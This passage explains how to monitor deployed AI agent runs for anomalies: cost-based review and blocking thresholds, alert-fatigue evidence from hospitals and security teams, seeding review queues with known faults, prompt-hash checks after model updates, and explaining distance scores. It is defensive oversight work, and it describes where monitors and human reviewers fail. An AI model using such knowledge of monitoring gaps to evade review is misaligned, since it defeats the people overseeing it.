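The cost rule can set both the review level and the blocking level. If blocking a normal run costs £50 and a miss costs £1,000, blocking is worthwhile only when L exceeds 100, compared with 10 for a review. With the first distance, the shop would block about 12 normal runs a day and review another 92. This assumes a review comes in time to prevent the damage. If refunds would go out before the review, it makes more sense to hold large ones until somebody has looked.

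Some responses to an alarm are milder. Canale and Soulis's detector for unapproved agents on company laptops only shows the user a notice and records that they acknowledged it, without blocking anything. Another option is to wait for more evidence, and *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses such waiting-time policies for computer networks. In the example, the odds that an alarm is real are 4 to 100. If the same customer account triggers an independent second alarm, the odds become 80 times higher, and the account's behaviour is about 76% likely to be a real anomaly. The two alarms often won't be independent, because a legitimate customer with unusual needs will trigger the monitor repeatedly.

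Naagarajan and Streif conclude that a monitor with such low precision should rank runs for human review, not replace that review. Reviewers could read the 20 runs with the largest distances each day, without setting a threshold. But the list would always have 20 entries, so it would look much the same on a day when an update breaks 500 runs. Also counting the runs above a fixed threshold would reveal the difference. Naagarajan and Streif also warn that somebody could use the scores to quietly discard failing runs, so they recommend keeping the alerts in the audit trail.

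### When a miss would be catastrophic

The last row of the cost table supports a low threshold. If a miss costs £100,000, detecting 99% of anomalies is worth almost 2,000 false alarms a day. But reading the false alarms would take more than 300 hours a day, and the calculation assumes that reviewers read the last alarm as carefully as the first.

The evidence on alert fatigue comes mostly from hospitals. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined how 112 clinicians responded to more than a million reminders and over 300,000 drug alerts. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per patient visit. It also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

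The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and responses to newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. This suggests that the density and repetition of alerts matter more than overall workload or the passing of time. But the study is observational, and rejecting a reminder may be the correct decision.

Other studies provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes British research in which nurses with more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those with fewer than ten. Part of that evidence is self-reported. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some staff said that useless alerts caused them less fatigue because they had stopped relying on them.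 A team that doesn't complain about its alarms may therefore have stopped reading them.

Security analysts cope in similar ways. Ndichu and colleagues list blanket suppression rules, skimming by severity and over-reliance on the severity scores that tools assign, all of which leave gaps that skilled attackers can exploit. Axelsson thought that staff would learn to ignore alarms if precision was low, even when there were few enough to investigate them all.

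Suppose reviewers recognise 95% of the real anomalies they are shown when they get 20 alarms a day. With the first distance, the monitor flags 59% of anomalies at that threshold, so the monitor and reviewers together catch about 56%. Lowering the threshold to produce about 100 alarms a day raises the monitor's detection rate to 80%, but they catch more anomalies overall only if reviewers still recognise more than about 70% of the real ones. If reviewers recognise only 40%, the overall catch rate falls to 32%.

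So a low threshold makes sense for catastrophic failures only if the response doesn't depend on tired people. Several measures can help:

- The operator can use the low threshold only where serious harm is possible. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 daily runs involve large refunds, and four of the five anomalies are among them. A 5% false-alarm rate on those runs gives about 15 false alarms and detects 94% of the four. Precision is about 20%, because anomalies are far more common in this group.
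- The system can hold irreversible actions automatically until a second check, such as confirming that the order number exists.
- One alarm can represent all the runs with the same cause. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network intrusion rules, found that rules without limits on repeated alerts caused significantly more work for analysts. Rules that matched very general signs of an attack also did so.
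- The operator can add known faults to the review queue. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites an experiment in which people who trained on alarms that were 52% real later judged a new set more accurately than people who trained on alarms that were 12% real. Adding five known faults to a queue with 17 false alarms and three real ones raises the share of real faults from 15% to 32%. It also shows whether the reviewers are still paying attention.

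### Investigating an alarm

Reviewers should check for a version change first, because it is quick. If alarms jump from 100 to 400 on the day of an update, they should treat the extra 300 as one incident. Narayanan and Nagaraj recommend storing a hash, a short code calculated from the text, for each approved system prompt and comparing it with the hash of the prompt in use. For the agents that could do the most harm, they compare the hashes on every call and check hourly whether the provider has released a new model version.

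If the model version has changed, their procedure suspends the agent, discards the baseline and builds a new one. An online shop may find this excessive, and could keep using the old version while it collects runs from the new one. Alarms caused by an update aren't necessarily false, because the update may have introduced a fault.

The next step is to find out which features account for the distance. Run B's squared Mahalanobis distance of 20 splits into two parts:

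1. The run made 12 tool calls, one standard deviation above the average of 10. This adds 1 point.
2. Normal runs with 12 calls use 23.6 thousand tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 1.74 thousand. Run B used 16 thousand, which is 4.36 standard deviations too few. This adds 4.36², or 19 points.

So 19 of the 20 points come from the combination, and it is useful to tell the reviewer that the run used far fewer tokens than expected for this many tool calls. With more features, the operator can remove one at a time and see how much the distance falls. Removing either feature from run B lowers the distance from 20 to 1. These reductions don't add up to the total distance, so they only show which features to examine first.

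Individual numbers in an embedding or activation vector mean little to a reviewer, and showing only the most unusual step can mislead, because that step is often not where the run went wrong. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests with the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the step with the largest activation distance matched the labelled point of failure in 53% of failed airline runs and 12% of failed retail runs. Always choosing the last step matched it in 88% and 96%, though this comparison favours the last step because most labels mark the point where the agent gave up. Even so, the reviewer should read the whole run, preferably next to a similar normal one.

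If the baseline contains no similar run, the task may be new. For example, the first customer to pay with two gift cards could trigger an alarm because no baseline run contains those calls. The reviewer should still check the outcome in the order database, since a new kind of request can also go wrong, and an attacker's request may look like a new task. If several such runs are correct, the operator can add them to the baseline as a separate task type.

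Reviewers should record whether each false alarm came from ordinary variation or from a harmless change. Many alarms from ordinary variation suggest that the threshold is too low, while many from harmless changes suggest that the baseline is out of date. Reviewers can also use these records to estimate precision. If eight of 200 alarms were real, the estimated precision is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.7% to 7.7%.
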